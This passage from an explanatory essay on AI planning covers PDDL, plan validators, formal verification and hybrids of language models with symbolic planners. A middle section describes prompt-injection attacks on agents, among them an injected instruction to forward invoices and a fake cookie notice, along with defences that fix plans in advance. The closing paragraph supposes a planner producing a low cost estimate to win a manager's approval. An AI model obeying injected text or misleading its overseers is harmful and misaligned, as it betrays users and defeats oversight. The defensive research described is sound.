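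Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels offers about two million places to click, far fewer than the number of possible messages. But nobody could write a schema for clicking at a given point. Foerster and colleagues observe that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. A finite list of actions therefore gives little protection unless someone has also specified what each one does.

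### When each action is a call to an agent

A classical planner can make the overall plan while a language-model agent carries out each step. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the planning conference ICAPS, tests this on travel booking. The planner uses a PDDL model of the trip to produce a plan with steps such as booking a flight, a hotel and a taxi. For each step, a booking agent built on Google's Gemma 4 model fetches the available options, with their prices and times, and picks one. The agent also has access to the budget, which the PDDL model leaves out, and may replace the planned item with a cheaper one.

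Every step still comes from the planner's list, but "book a hotel" no longer determines which hotel, at what price or for what time. The planner cannot list every possibility, because including every airline, departure time and layover would make the model too large to plan with, and because the agent learns what is available only by querying the booking service partway through the step. Language models are also somewhat unpredictable. According to Daneshi and colleagues, planners that allow for several outcomes of an action are a poor fit because here the agent chooses part of the outcome itself.

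They sort the agent's failures into two classes. In a Type I failure it books nothing, perhaps because it has invented a booking or used up its allowance of 1,000 tokens for reasoning, and the system tries again. In a Type II failure the booking goes through but no longer fits the plan. This happens in two ways:

- The agent books something other than the planned item. The system keeps the booking, records it in the PDDL problem and plans the remaining steps again.
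- The times clash, for example when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. and check-in is at 3 p.m. The system removes the booking that caused the clash, keeps the others and makes a new plan.

These repairs depend on knowing what has happened. In the formalism described earlier, the schema determines the next state. Here a second language-model agent works out which facts each booking has changed, and Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that agents can report the state wrongly. If the system mistook a successful booking for a failed one and tried again, it would pay twice. Removing a booking also works only if the hotel or airline will cancel it. Daneshi and colleagues demonstrate the approach but don't measure how often recovery succeeds, and they don't yet have a procedure for trips where no available option fits the budget.

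The agent's tools now set many of the limits on its actions that schemas used to set. An agent that has only a booking service cannot email anyone, however it interprets its step. *Kaer* (2026) applies this principle to groups of agents by restricting each one to the capabilities for its subtask. The planner revises the plan only when a subtask fails, and it receives the type of failure but not the agent's own account, which an attacker might have written.

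### Fixing the calls before reading outside data

That precaution is needed because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. If a web page contains the sentence "forward the invoices to this address", an agent that reads the page may do so. This attack, called prompt injection, lets a stranger add steps to a plan.

Several designs fix the agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss". The model commits to two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the boss, and leaves the body of the email blank. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change what the email says. In the paper's strictest pattern, the model only picks from a list of predefined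 actions and never sees their results. This limits the model nearly as tightly as a classical planner and makes it about as inflexible.

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. One language model writes the program from the user's request. A second model extracts values from untrusted material but has no tools, and those values never go back to the first model. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and blocks any call that breaks the rules for that tool.

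Rules about the values in a plan can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The agent in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) writes its whole plan once and never revises it. Before any tool runs, a checking program follows each value through the plan and rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted data. Girrens and Wang tested the agent with a small model on 97 tasks in office work, workplace chat, travel and banking. It completed 53.0% of the tasks with the steps fixed but no checks on data, and 29.0% with the checks added, mostly because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information.

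The checks added little protection in this test, reducing the number of successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. But the attacks relied largely on injected instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. The checks would matter more against someone who puts a false account number on an invoice that the user has asked the agent to pay.

Fixed plans are much harder to write for computer use, because a planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for whatever might appear on it. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with ordinary tools. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 tasks. The adapted system completed 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 when given five attempts.

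An attacker could also exploit a plan's branches. The plans included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

Seip and colleagues later tested the same design on 36 harmless computer tasks. It completed 8.3% of them, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. Their less strict design lets the planner see the parts of the screen that it can identify as controlled by the site operator. A value from anywhere else can guide an important action only if it matches an independent source, such as the user's contact book. This raised completion to between 30.6% and 38.9%, depending on the model. Neither protected agent fell for any attacks in the tests, while the unprotected agent fell for up to 46% of those in one set.

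Fixing the steps doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that writes a program before it sees any content from the live website. The program can use only operations from a prepared list. Each entry on the list gives the inputs, what must be true beforehand, what the operation changes and how it can fail, which makes it very nearly an action schema. (*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) also has tools declare preconditions and postconditions, so that a program can catch a faulty sequence before running it.)

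Across three language models, Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 tasks on test websites. An agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one completed 66.7% with the same list and documentation, and 55.1% with only a browser. Baya's lead varied considerably between models and was only 2.4 percentage points with one of them. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the step-by-step agent with the list, and cost about twice as much. In a separate security test, none of the injected instructions redirected it.

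Making the list took a lot of human work, which the measured costs do not include. One shop's documentation described product options as optional, but the shop required a size and a colour to add a shirt to the cart. A forum had no operation for voting or replying. Chow and colleagues found such gaps by inspecting each site and filled them by hand, and someone would have to update the list whenever a site changed. This is much the same work as writing a domain model.

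Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that planned everything in advance stopped early more often than a step-by-step agent, and it recommends the latter for sites that change or whose data determine the next move. Baya can handle a choice that depends on data if the program already contains a branch for each possibility. It cannot accept the request "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because that would let whoever wrote the email choose the actions.

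## Checking a plan against constraints

A plan made entirely of permitted actions can still fail if it uses one at the wrong time or ends before reaching the goal. With a classical planner, a second program could find these faults before anyone acted on the plan.

### Running a plan through VAL

The best-known program of this kind is VAL, by Howey, Long and Fox (2004). They built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans from rival planners. It reads the domain file, the task file and the plan. For a plan like the delivery, it applies the steps in order from the start state, updating the state after each one. It rejects the plan at the first missing precondition. If every step passes and the final state contains every goal fact, the plan is valid.

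Suppose the delivery plan has three steps: load the package in Paris, drive from Paris to London, and unload the package in Paris. The first two steps pass. The third requires the truck to be in Paris and the package to be on the truck, but by then the truck is in London, so VAL rejects the plan.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only the failure. Howey and colleagues added advice for people who build plans themselves, as in their own work on operations for the Beagle 2 Mars lander. The advice states which condition must become true. In this example, the truck must be in Paris before the third step. If only one action could achieve that, the program makes the repair itself, here by having the truck drive back from London. All four steps of the repaired plan can be executed, but they leave the package in Paris. VAL would reject the plan again because the goal fact is missing. The author had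 written the wrong city, a mistake that can't be identified from the files.

Checking gets harder when quantities change during an action. A lander's battery, for example, must stay above a minimum charge the whole time an instrument is running, so checking the charge only at the start and end is not enough. Howey and colleagues discuss the condition that *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 stays above zero while *t* goes from 0 to 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 when *t* is 1. VAL has to find every point where such a curve crosses zero, so Howey and colleagues restricted it to curves for which it could do this reliably.

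A shared validator also gave planner builders a common interpretation of PDDL. The builders of a planner might prove that it produces only correct plans, but the proof would rely on their own interpretation of the language.

### Why checking is easier than finding

The work VAL does to check a simple plan grows in proportion to the plan's length. If each step involves ten facts, checking a plan of a thousand steps takes about ten thousand lookups.

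Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists, as opposed to checking a given plan, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for all the others.

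The first of the proof's two parts shows that modest memory is enough. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether such a plan leads from one state to another, a program can pick a possible halfway state and check each half of the plan the same way, splitting it again until only single steps remain. Trying every possible halfway state takes an enormous amount of time, but *n* halvings reduce 2ⁿ steps to one, so the program needs to remember only about *n* states at once.

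The second half of the proof shows that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Bylander turned each operation of a computer with limited memory into an action. The action's preconditions describe the memory's contents before the operation, and its effects describe them afterwards. A plan exists exactly when the computer would output "yes".

This remains true if every action has only two preconditions and two effects, like driving, loading and unloading in the delivery example. Deliveries themselves are easy to plan, but the theorem covers every possible task with actions that small, including very contrived ones.

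Completeness compares the difficulty of problems but does not give a running time. Nobody has proved that planning has no quick method because, as Bylander notes, nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE lacks one. Checking a plan isn't always quick, because some tasks with short descriptions have only very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs fits in a small PDDL file, but its shortest solution has 2³⁰ − 1 (about 1.07 billion) moves, and a validator would have to go through every one.

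### Proving the checker correct

With a validator, the user can trust a smaller program instead of the planner, but that program may have bugs of its own. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that the rules for actions that take time and overlap are complicated, and that the validator VAL is hard to inspect because it implements them in C++. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, software for building mathematical proofs in which a small core checks every inference. They then wrote a validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan meets the definition.

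On problems from a 2014 planning competition, the new validator agreed with VAL every time. It was slower but never needed more than a second. VAL has a setting for the minimum gap between actions, and it rejects valid plans if the user sets the gap too high. The new validator doesn't need this setting. The code that reads the input files hasn't been proven correct, so users still have to trust it. They also have to trust the validator's definition of a valid plan, because no proof can show that it matches what people mean by the term.

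Planners sometimes report that no plan exists. Such a report can be wrong, and there is no plan to run as a check. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, compared Madagascar, a leading planner, with a slower program they had proved correct. Madagascar sometimes reported that a task had no plan of a certain length when one existed.

A planner can support a report that no plan exists with a certificate. Suppose a truck must take a package from Paris to London, but the road is closed. The certificate could be the set of states in which the truck is in Paris and the package is either in Paris or on the truck. Without repeating the planner's search, a checker can confirm that the start state is in the set, that no available action leads out of it, and that no state in it meets the goal.

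Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that such certificates can be exponentially longer than the task in the worst case, unless two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same. Their own system handles actions that take time and overlap. A translator that they proved correct turns the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. A fast model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, then searches for a route to the goal. If it finds none, it produces a certificate, which is checked by another program that has been proved correct. The model checker itself has no proof of correctness, but it doesn't need one because the certificate checker would reject a faulty certificate.

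The same technique can show that a disaster is impossible if the disaster is set as the goal. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes how engineers test a domain model this way with a model checker. The checker searches for a plan that breaks a safety requirement. If it finds one, the engineers correct the model. If a complete search finds none, no plan made from that model can break the requirement. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the model, so this works only for models of moderate size.

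All these guarantees cover only the model. Cesta and colleagues warn that a plan can be correct according to an inaccurate or incomplete model and still be useless in the world. For example, even a validator that has been proven correct cannot detect that the delivery file leaves out customs.

### The Remote Agent aboard Deep Space 1

A sound plan can also fail because of the program that carries it out, as happened with NASA's Remote Agent. In May 1999 this software took control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Its planner made plans on board from goals and a written domain model. A second component, the executive, sent the commands to carry out each plan, and a third diagnosed failures. Nobody could review a plan before the executive began to act on it.

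*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes tests of the planner and its model. The testers ran 289 cases that varied the goals, starting conditions and timing. One set covered every pair of the values they had selected. Running and analysing all the cases took six working weeks. A separate program compared each plan with a list of requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. It could also compare plans with the domain model, but the testers saw "little point in validating the model against itself".

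The tests covered pairs of values and missed a bug that depended on three: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation window and the length of a turn. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues add in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the testers had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real ones could take more than an hour. Shortly before the flight, the team also had to compress the main scenario from six days to two. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time before finding a plan. The team ran 88 more tests, concentrating on moments when a new plan would have a different structure. They concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, and they prepared a procedure in case it did.

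*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how another group, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, had examined part of the executive in 1997. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. The executive ran several tasks at once, so they used a model checker called SPIN to explore the different orders in which the tasks' steps could occur.

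SPIN exposed five errors. The summary of the work calls all five concurrency errors, which appear only when parallel tasks interleave in certain orders, but the detailed account describes one as a minor inefficiency. In one of the serious errors, a task checked for new events and went to sleep if there were none, so it missed any event that arrived after the check but before it fell asleep. The fix was to stop other tasks from running during that interval.

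The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday 17 May. By seven the next morning, ground staff could see that it had failed to order the engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but the plan had stalled. The team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

The fault was in the executive. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, because one had missed an event that occurred after it checked for the event but before it began to wait. Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake two years earlier, but this one was in a part of the executive that programmers wrote after that analysis. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground. NASA then gave the code to the group without telling them where the fault was. In one weekend, they found a suspicious passage by reading the code and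 confirmed the deadlock with a model checker.

Engineers wrote a correction, but the mission team decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they had too little time to test it. On Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario with the fault still in place, and it completed the remaining objectives. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults during the flight, so better checks on its plans would not have prevented the stall.

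### Checking a neural policy

Checking a policy means checking its choices in every situation it may meet, because it does not provide a finished plan for a validator to run. This is easy for the delivery, where a checker can start from each of the six states, follow the table, and see whether the package reaches London. But even a small Sokoban board has tens of millions of positions, and a robot's sensor readings have too many possible values to list.

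*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that check single decisions from methods that check whole runs. To check a decision, someone specifies a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program determines whether any input in the range produces one of those outputs. In one example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The range includes all sensor readings close to the expected one, to allow for noise, and the unsafe output is choosing to go forward.

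Some programs search for a single bad input, which gives developers a concrete failure to study. Others calculate limits on the outputs for the whole range at once. Suppose a tiny network receives one reading, *x*, which lies between 1 and 2. It gives "forward" a score of 2*x* and "turn" a score of 3*x* + 0.5, and the robot does whichever scores higher. The score for going forward lies between 2 and 4, and the score for turning between 3.5 and 6.5. These ranges overlap, so the limits alone do not rule out going forward. But both scores depend on the same *x*, and splitting its range in two settles the matter:

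| Reading *x* | Highest score for "forward" | Lowest score for "turn" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4 | 5 |

In each half, turning always wins. A realistic network has many inputs, and halving the range of 30 of them gives more than a billion combinations. Verification tools choose their splits cleverly, but the exact problem is NP-hard for common kinds of network, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long. Katz and colleagues proved the NP-hardness result in 2017 and demonstrated their own method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Tools have improved a great deal since, but Marzari and colleagues still describe the trade-off between scale and precision as especially acute for policies with many inputs. Their comparison of methods has one entry for transformers, the type of network behind language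 models, and marks it as not ready for direct use on policies.

A series of individually acceptable decisions can still end badly, for instance if a robot drifts a little further off course with each one. Only three of the 17 entries in the comparison deal with more than one step. Checking a whole run also requires predicting what each action leads to, and a guarantee requires someone to supply a readable model of the environment, even though the learned policy can act without one.

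Vinzent and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with problems from classical planning. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), they grouped states that agree on certain selected facts, then checked whether the policy could move from a starting group to an unsafe one. Grouping keeps every real route, though it can add false ones, so if the policy can't reach an unsafe group, it is safe in the model. The method requires access to the network's weights, a formal model of the problem, and a person to select the facts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that a model with a limited number of separate states is usually unrealistic for robots, and the number of states can grow explosively.

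Other methods give weaker guarantees. Some estimate the probability of an unsafe decision instead of ruling one out. A "shield" checks each action just before the policy takes it and blocks unsafe ones, though researchers have tried shields mainly in small, simple environments. If the rule used to identify unsafe actions is itself a trained network, someone has to verify that network too.

Developers can also test a policy by running it many times. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the tests resemble the conditions of real use. That may be good enough for a warehouse robot that can stop safely, but it is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Testers must also decide which failures the policy caused. No policy could solve a Sokoban puzzle that starts with a box stuck in a corner, but if the policy pushed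 the box there, it made its mistake many moves before the run ended.

### Plans in ordinary language

VAL can check a step such as driving from Paris to London because the schema defines exactly what the step requires and changes. The step "let the recipient know" has no such definition, so a plan containing it can't be valid or invalid in any exact sense. A person or a language model can translate the plan into PDDL so that a validator can be run, but the validator checks only the translation, which may have lost the detail that made the original plan bad.

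The other option is to have a language model judge the plan directly. In 2023 Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to check its own block-stacking plans, and it accepted most of the invalid ones. Current models are far more capable and probably make many fewer such mistakes, but long plans still require very high accuracy. If a checker judges each step with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of checking a 1,000-step plan without a mistake. If a plan is already in PDDL, a language model would do better to run VAL than to check the plan itself.

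One advantage of using a language model as a checker is that it can raise objections that no file mentions. For example, it might point out that customs could hold the package, and a person can look into that even if the language model is generally unreliable. Its approval is less useful, because it means only that the language model found nothing wrong, whereas VAL's approval means exactly that the plan is valid under the planning model. If the same language model wrote the plan, it may overlook the same problem twice. The Remote Agent's planning team faced a similar risk because it wrote the requirements for testing its own planner, and it reduced that risk by having spacecraft engineers review them.

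## Language models combined with symbolic planners and checkers

Unlike a classical planner, a language model can work from a loosely worded request but cannot guarantee that its plans are valid under a domain model. Researchers have combined the two in three main ways. The language model can propose plans for other programs to check, write the goal or domain model for a classical planner to use, or write code that guides the planner's search.

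### Proposing plans to outside critics

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call their version LLM-Modulo. It is a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translators, which may also be language models, convert the plan into the format each critic needs. VAL, for instance, needs PDDL actions.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether the preconditions hold, the times fit and the budget is enough. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and a language model can fill this role.
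4. If the critics object, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt and the language model tries again. An objection can be a bare rejection, a list of faults or a suggested repair.
5. Once every hard critic accepts a plan, the system returns it.

This loop runs without people by design. An expert helps build the domain model once per domain, and a user clarifies each problem once. Prompting by hand in every round would take too long, and a person who knows the answer can unintentionally lead the language model to it.

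GPT-4 alone solved about a third of block-stacking problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan validator VAL, it solved 82% of them and 70% of delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking problems by renaming everything in them, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely proposed a plausible plan and critics can only reject bad ones. On a travel-planning test, the best earlier prompting method completed 0.7% of requests with GPT-3.5. Automated critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but most requests remained unsolved.

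Kambhampati and colleagues argued from the premise that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. When they wrote, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were correct on average. That premise no longer holds, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner in the comparison described earlier.

A strong language model doesn't need 15 rounds of correction to stack blocks, so part of the case for outside critics no longer applies to it. But a sound checker is useful however good the planner is, because it lets a user rely on a plan without relying on whoever wrote it. If a language model gets 99% of its plans right, the user still doesn't know which 1% are wrong. VAL can identify the ones that break the rules of the domain model.

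As planners improve and invalid plans become rare, a larger share of the remaining bad plans are ones that the domain model permits, which VAL cannot detect. An unreliable critic is also more likely to accept a bad plan when it is used in a loop, because the system keeps submitting plans until the critic accepts one. If a critic wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans and its errors are independent, it has a 14% chance of accepting at least one of 15 bad plans.

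LLM-Modulo therefore restores checkable plans, and also bounded actions if VAL is one of the critics. It restores the readable model only for the checker, and it still does not meet the capability condition. A plan that exploits a dispatcher's habits can pass every hard critic.

### Translating a request into a goal

If a classical planner makes the plan, the language model's wider knowledge can affect that plan only through the files the planner reads. In the most limited setup, the language model writes only the goal.

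*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) compares language models on this task for a company that uses planners to test video games. Experts write a domain model once for each game, and the game supplies the start state, but every test needs its own goal. The researchers collected 90 goals in ordinary English from colleagues, most of whom had never used PDDL. The domain models could express half of these goals, and the correct response to the rest was to refuse and explain why.

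| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal when it should have refused | Refused when it should have written a goal | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The kinds of error matter more than the totals. A needless refusal is inconvenient but visible to the user. Writing a goal for a request that the domain cannot express is worse, because the planner then plans for a different goal. One such request was to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. A goal of having 10,000 resources would be valid PDDL, but it would omit the time limit. The models made 18 errors of this kind in 270 attempts, even though Balyo and colleagues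 had tried to reduce them by adding reasons for refusal to the prompt. The scores also imply four or five errors that fit none of the table's columns. By elimination, these were well-formed goals that meant something other than what the person had asked for.

Later checks cannot catch a goal like that. Another of the requests was "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it." Suppose a language model translates this as the single fact that the gun is loaded, and the gun starts out loaded. A syntax checker accepts the goal, and a second program confirms that the domain model contains the gun and the fact. The planner returns a plan with no steps, and VAL reports it as valid because the goal fact is already true. The tester may then record a pass even though the gun was never fired. All these programs take the goal from the same file, and none of them receives the original request.

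In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can happen when a language model writes the whole task file, including the objects and start state. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, a correct domain model. In one set of tests, 83% of the files led to a plan that VAL approved, but only 42% described the right task.

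They also had a language model compare each file with the original request. In a manual audit of 24 files, its verdict was right 13 times. It accepted 12 files, of which 9 were faithful to the request, and rejected 12, of which 8 were also faithful. In this small sample, 75% of the files it accepted were faithful, only slightly more than the 71% of all the files.

Stronger models did much better. On the classical tasks where Rosa and colleagues could test meaning automatically, 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were equivalent to the correct one. The evidence is less clear for tasks that involve time or quantities, where almost all the files led to valid plans but at most 25% matched the reference file. That comparison required an almost exact match, so many of the other files may also have been correct.

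### Writing the whole domain model

An error in a domain model can affect every plan made from it. A missing precondition is particularly easy to overlook, because it usually makes planning easier.

In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the actions of a domain model one at a time from short descriptions. Programs and language models check each action for errors such as undefined types or two names for the same fact. Two classical planners then try to solve a sample problem. The system accepts the domain model if either planner finds a plan. Otherwise, language models discuss the failure and revise the domain model.

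The researchers tested the generated models on ten new problems in each of ten domains. Planners found plans for 95% of the problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model and 93% with GPT-5-mini. In Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with long action descriptions, the figures were 47% and 33%. These scores count any plan that works in the generated model, even if it would fail in the original. In Movie, a simple domain, both language models recovered only 85% of the true effects, yet planners found plans for every problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can be invalid even when it includes nearly all the true preconditions and effects.

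*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, running the final plans in a simulator that the system could not access while writing the PDDL. The system writes both the domain model and the task file, and it can call a syntax checker and a planner repeatedly within a limit of 50 steps. It can also have a plan reviewed by a second language model, which sees the original description and the plan but not the PDDL, so the formal model's assumptions don't influence the review.

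With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the planner found plans that worked in the simulator for 95 of 106 problems. It found no plan for two problems, and its plans for the other nine failed. A few of these failures may have come from converting the plans into the simulator's format, which went wrong for about 2% of correct plans. Without the reviewer, 28 plans failed in the simulator. When the same language model planned directly, without PDDL, it solved 79 problems.

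The reviewer helped most in a domain where a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The description omits the rule that a ring cannot come out from under another one. A domain model without that rule is still well formed, but it allows plans that pull out the bottom ring. The reviewer could flag this as physically impossible, and the success rate rose from 40% to 93%. In the Tower of Hanoi, the success rate fell from 85% to 75%, but the drop may be due to chance because each version was run only once on 20 problems.

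Neither a planner nor VAL can reveal a missing rule if the generated model is the only one available. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, compare the generated model with a correct one by testing plans in both directions. Let *P* be a sample of plans that are valid in the correct model and *P′* a sample that are valid in the generated one. The score is

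½ × (share of *P* valid in the generated model + share of *P′* valid in the correct model)

Suppose a generated drive schema does not require a route. Every correct plan still works in it, so the first share is 100%. If half the plans made from it include driving where there is no road, the second share is 50% and the score is 75%. A model that is too strict has the opposite pattern because it rules out good plans. The second share matters more for safety because a model that is too permissive allows bad plans.

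GPT-5-mini averaged 54% over eight domains without feedback on its first attempt, and up to 72% with feedback. With the most elaborate feedback, it produced at least one perfect score in every domain, but only 34 in 160 runs. Someone without a correct model could not tell which runs were perfect. The feedback also came from problems and plans built with the correct model, so a user without that model would need another source of examples. The language models in these three studies are fairly small, so their error rates are probably higher than those of the best current models.

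When people write the domain model and a language model writes only the goal, all four conditions hold again for the planner. When a language model also writes the domain model, the planner is just as narrow, but the list of actions and the validity check are only as good as the domain model file. Someone therefore has to read that file, which is still in a readable form.

### Writing code that guides the search

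In the third arrangement, people supply the domain model and goal, and the language model helps the planner find a plan faster. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models for heuristics, which are functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. They used these heuristics in greedy best-first search. The search repeatedly takes the unexplored state with the lowest estimate, finds every action whose preconditions hold there, and adds the resulting states to those left to explore, until it reaches a state that meets the goal.

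A bad heuristic can slow this search, but it cannot make a plan invalid. In the delivery example, suppose the heuristic wrongly rates a state with the truck in London as close to the goal, even though the package is still in Paris. The search then tries driving first. The only action available in London is to drive back, because the package is not there to load. The search returns to the other state on its list, with the package on the truck, and finds the correct three-step plan. The mistake adds one step to the search. The plan is still valid because the planner's own code determines which actions are possible and whether the goal has been met, while the heuristic affects only the order in which the planner examines states.

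For each of eight domains, the researchers had a language model write 25 heuristics in Python, tried them on small training problems and kept the best. The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 larger test problems. A widely used general heuristic solved 243 in the same planner, and the best traditional heuristic solved 324 in a much faster planner written in C++. Some of the generated heuristics crashed on every training problem, and the selection step discarded them. The experiments cost about $7 in total in model fees. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar method to problems that are hard to write in PDDL. Both the task and the heuristic are written as ordinary program code that people can inspect and test.

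In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) went further and had language models write whole policies in Python. Each policy receives a state and a list of the actions allowed in it, then picks an action. If its choice isn't on the list, a small program around the policy substitutes a random action that is. Because every step is allowed and the system returns a plan only when it reaches the goal, the plan needs no separate check.

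These policies can still run forever without reaching the goal. They solved all 90 test problems in each of six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Choosing between a policy and a search for each domain, based on results from small problems, solved 630 of 900 problems in total, compared with 557 for LAMA, a leading classical planner. Some delivery plans from the policies were about 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policies sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. To guarantee that a program will find a plan, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has language models write the program together with a proof in the formal language Lean, and a trusted checker verifies the proof.

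This arrangement keeps the readable model, the bounded actions and the checkable plans, and it greatly limits what the language model's wider knowledge can do. But the generated code can still influence which valid plan the planner finds first. In the wildlife example, the route that leaks oil in front of the fountain and the route that cleans it up both reach the factory, and a heuristic could favour either. The argument for validity also depends on the heuristic only returning a number. Python code running inside a planner could in principle alter the planner's data, so a cautious user would isolate the code or run VAL on the finished plan.

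### Reviewing the model and the goal

A sound checker or search can stop every invalid plan, so any errors that get past it are in the domain model or the goal. Formal proofs have the same limitation. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when Lean checks a language model's reasoning step by step, the language model still writes the statements to be proved and decides which cases they cover.

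People therefore have to review both the model and the goal. The goal takes much less work. It is often a few lines long, and the person who made the request is well placed to notice that it omits firing the gun. A domain model takes longer to review, but one review can serve many tasks. The correct Barman model has 109 preconditions and effects, and the version that GPT-5-mini wrote for Liu and colleagues lacked about eight of them. Such gaps are as easy to miss as customs was in the delivery file, especially for a reviewer who didn't write the actions and so hasn't had to think each one through.

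The ring-stacking results suggest that reviewers should look at sample plans as well as read the file, because a missing rule can be obvious once a plan breaks it. A reviewer can also write plans that should fail, such as driving to a city that no road reaches, and confirm that VAL rejects them. This tests whether the model is too permissive without needing a correct model for comparison, but only for the failures the reviewer thinks to try.

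## The goal a planner pursues and the reasons it gives

A person who reads the goal in a task file knows everything a classical planner will try to achieve, because the search has no other test for when to stop. If the user changes "package in London" to "package in Paris", the next plan will serve the new goal as well as the last plan served the old one, since nothing carries over between runs. The four conditions assume that a planner works this way.

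A classical planner also has no model of the person who reads its plan, unless someone writes one. Suppose the delivery company adds the manager's approval to the goal and defines an action that obtains it once the manager has seen a low cost estimate. The planner would include a step that produces a low estimate, whether or not the estimate was accurate. But anyone who read the file could find the lines responsible.

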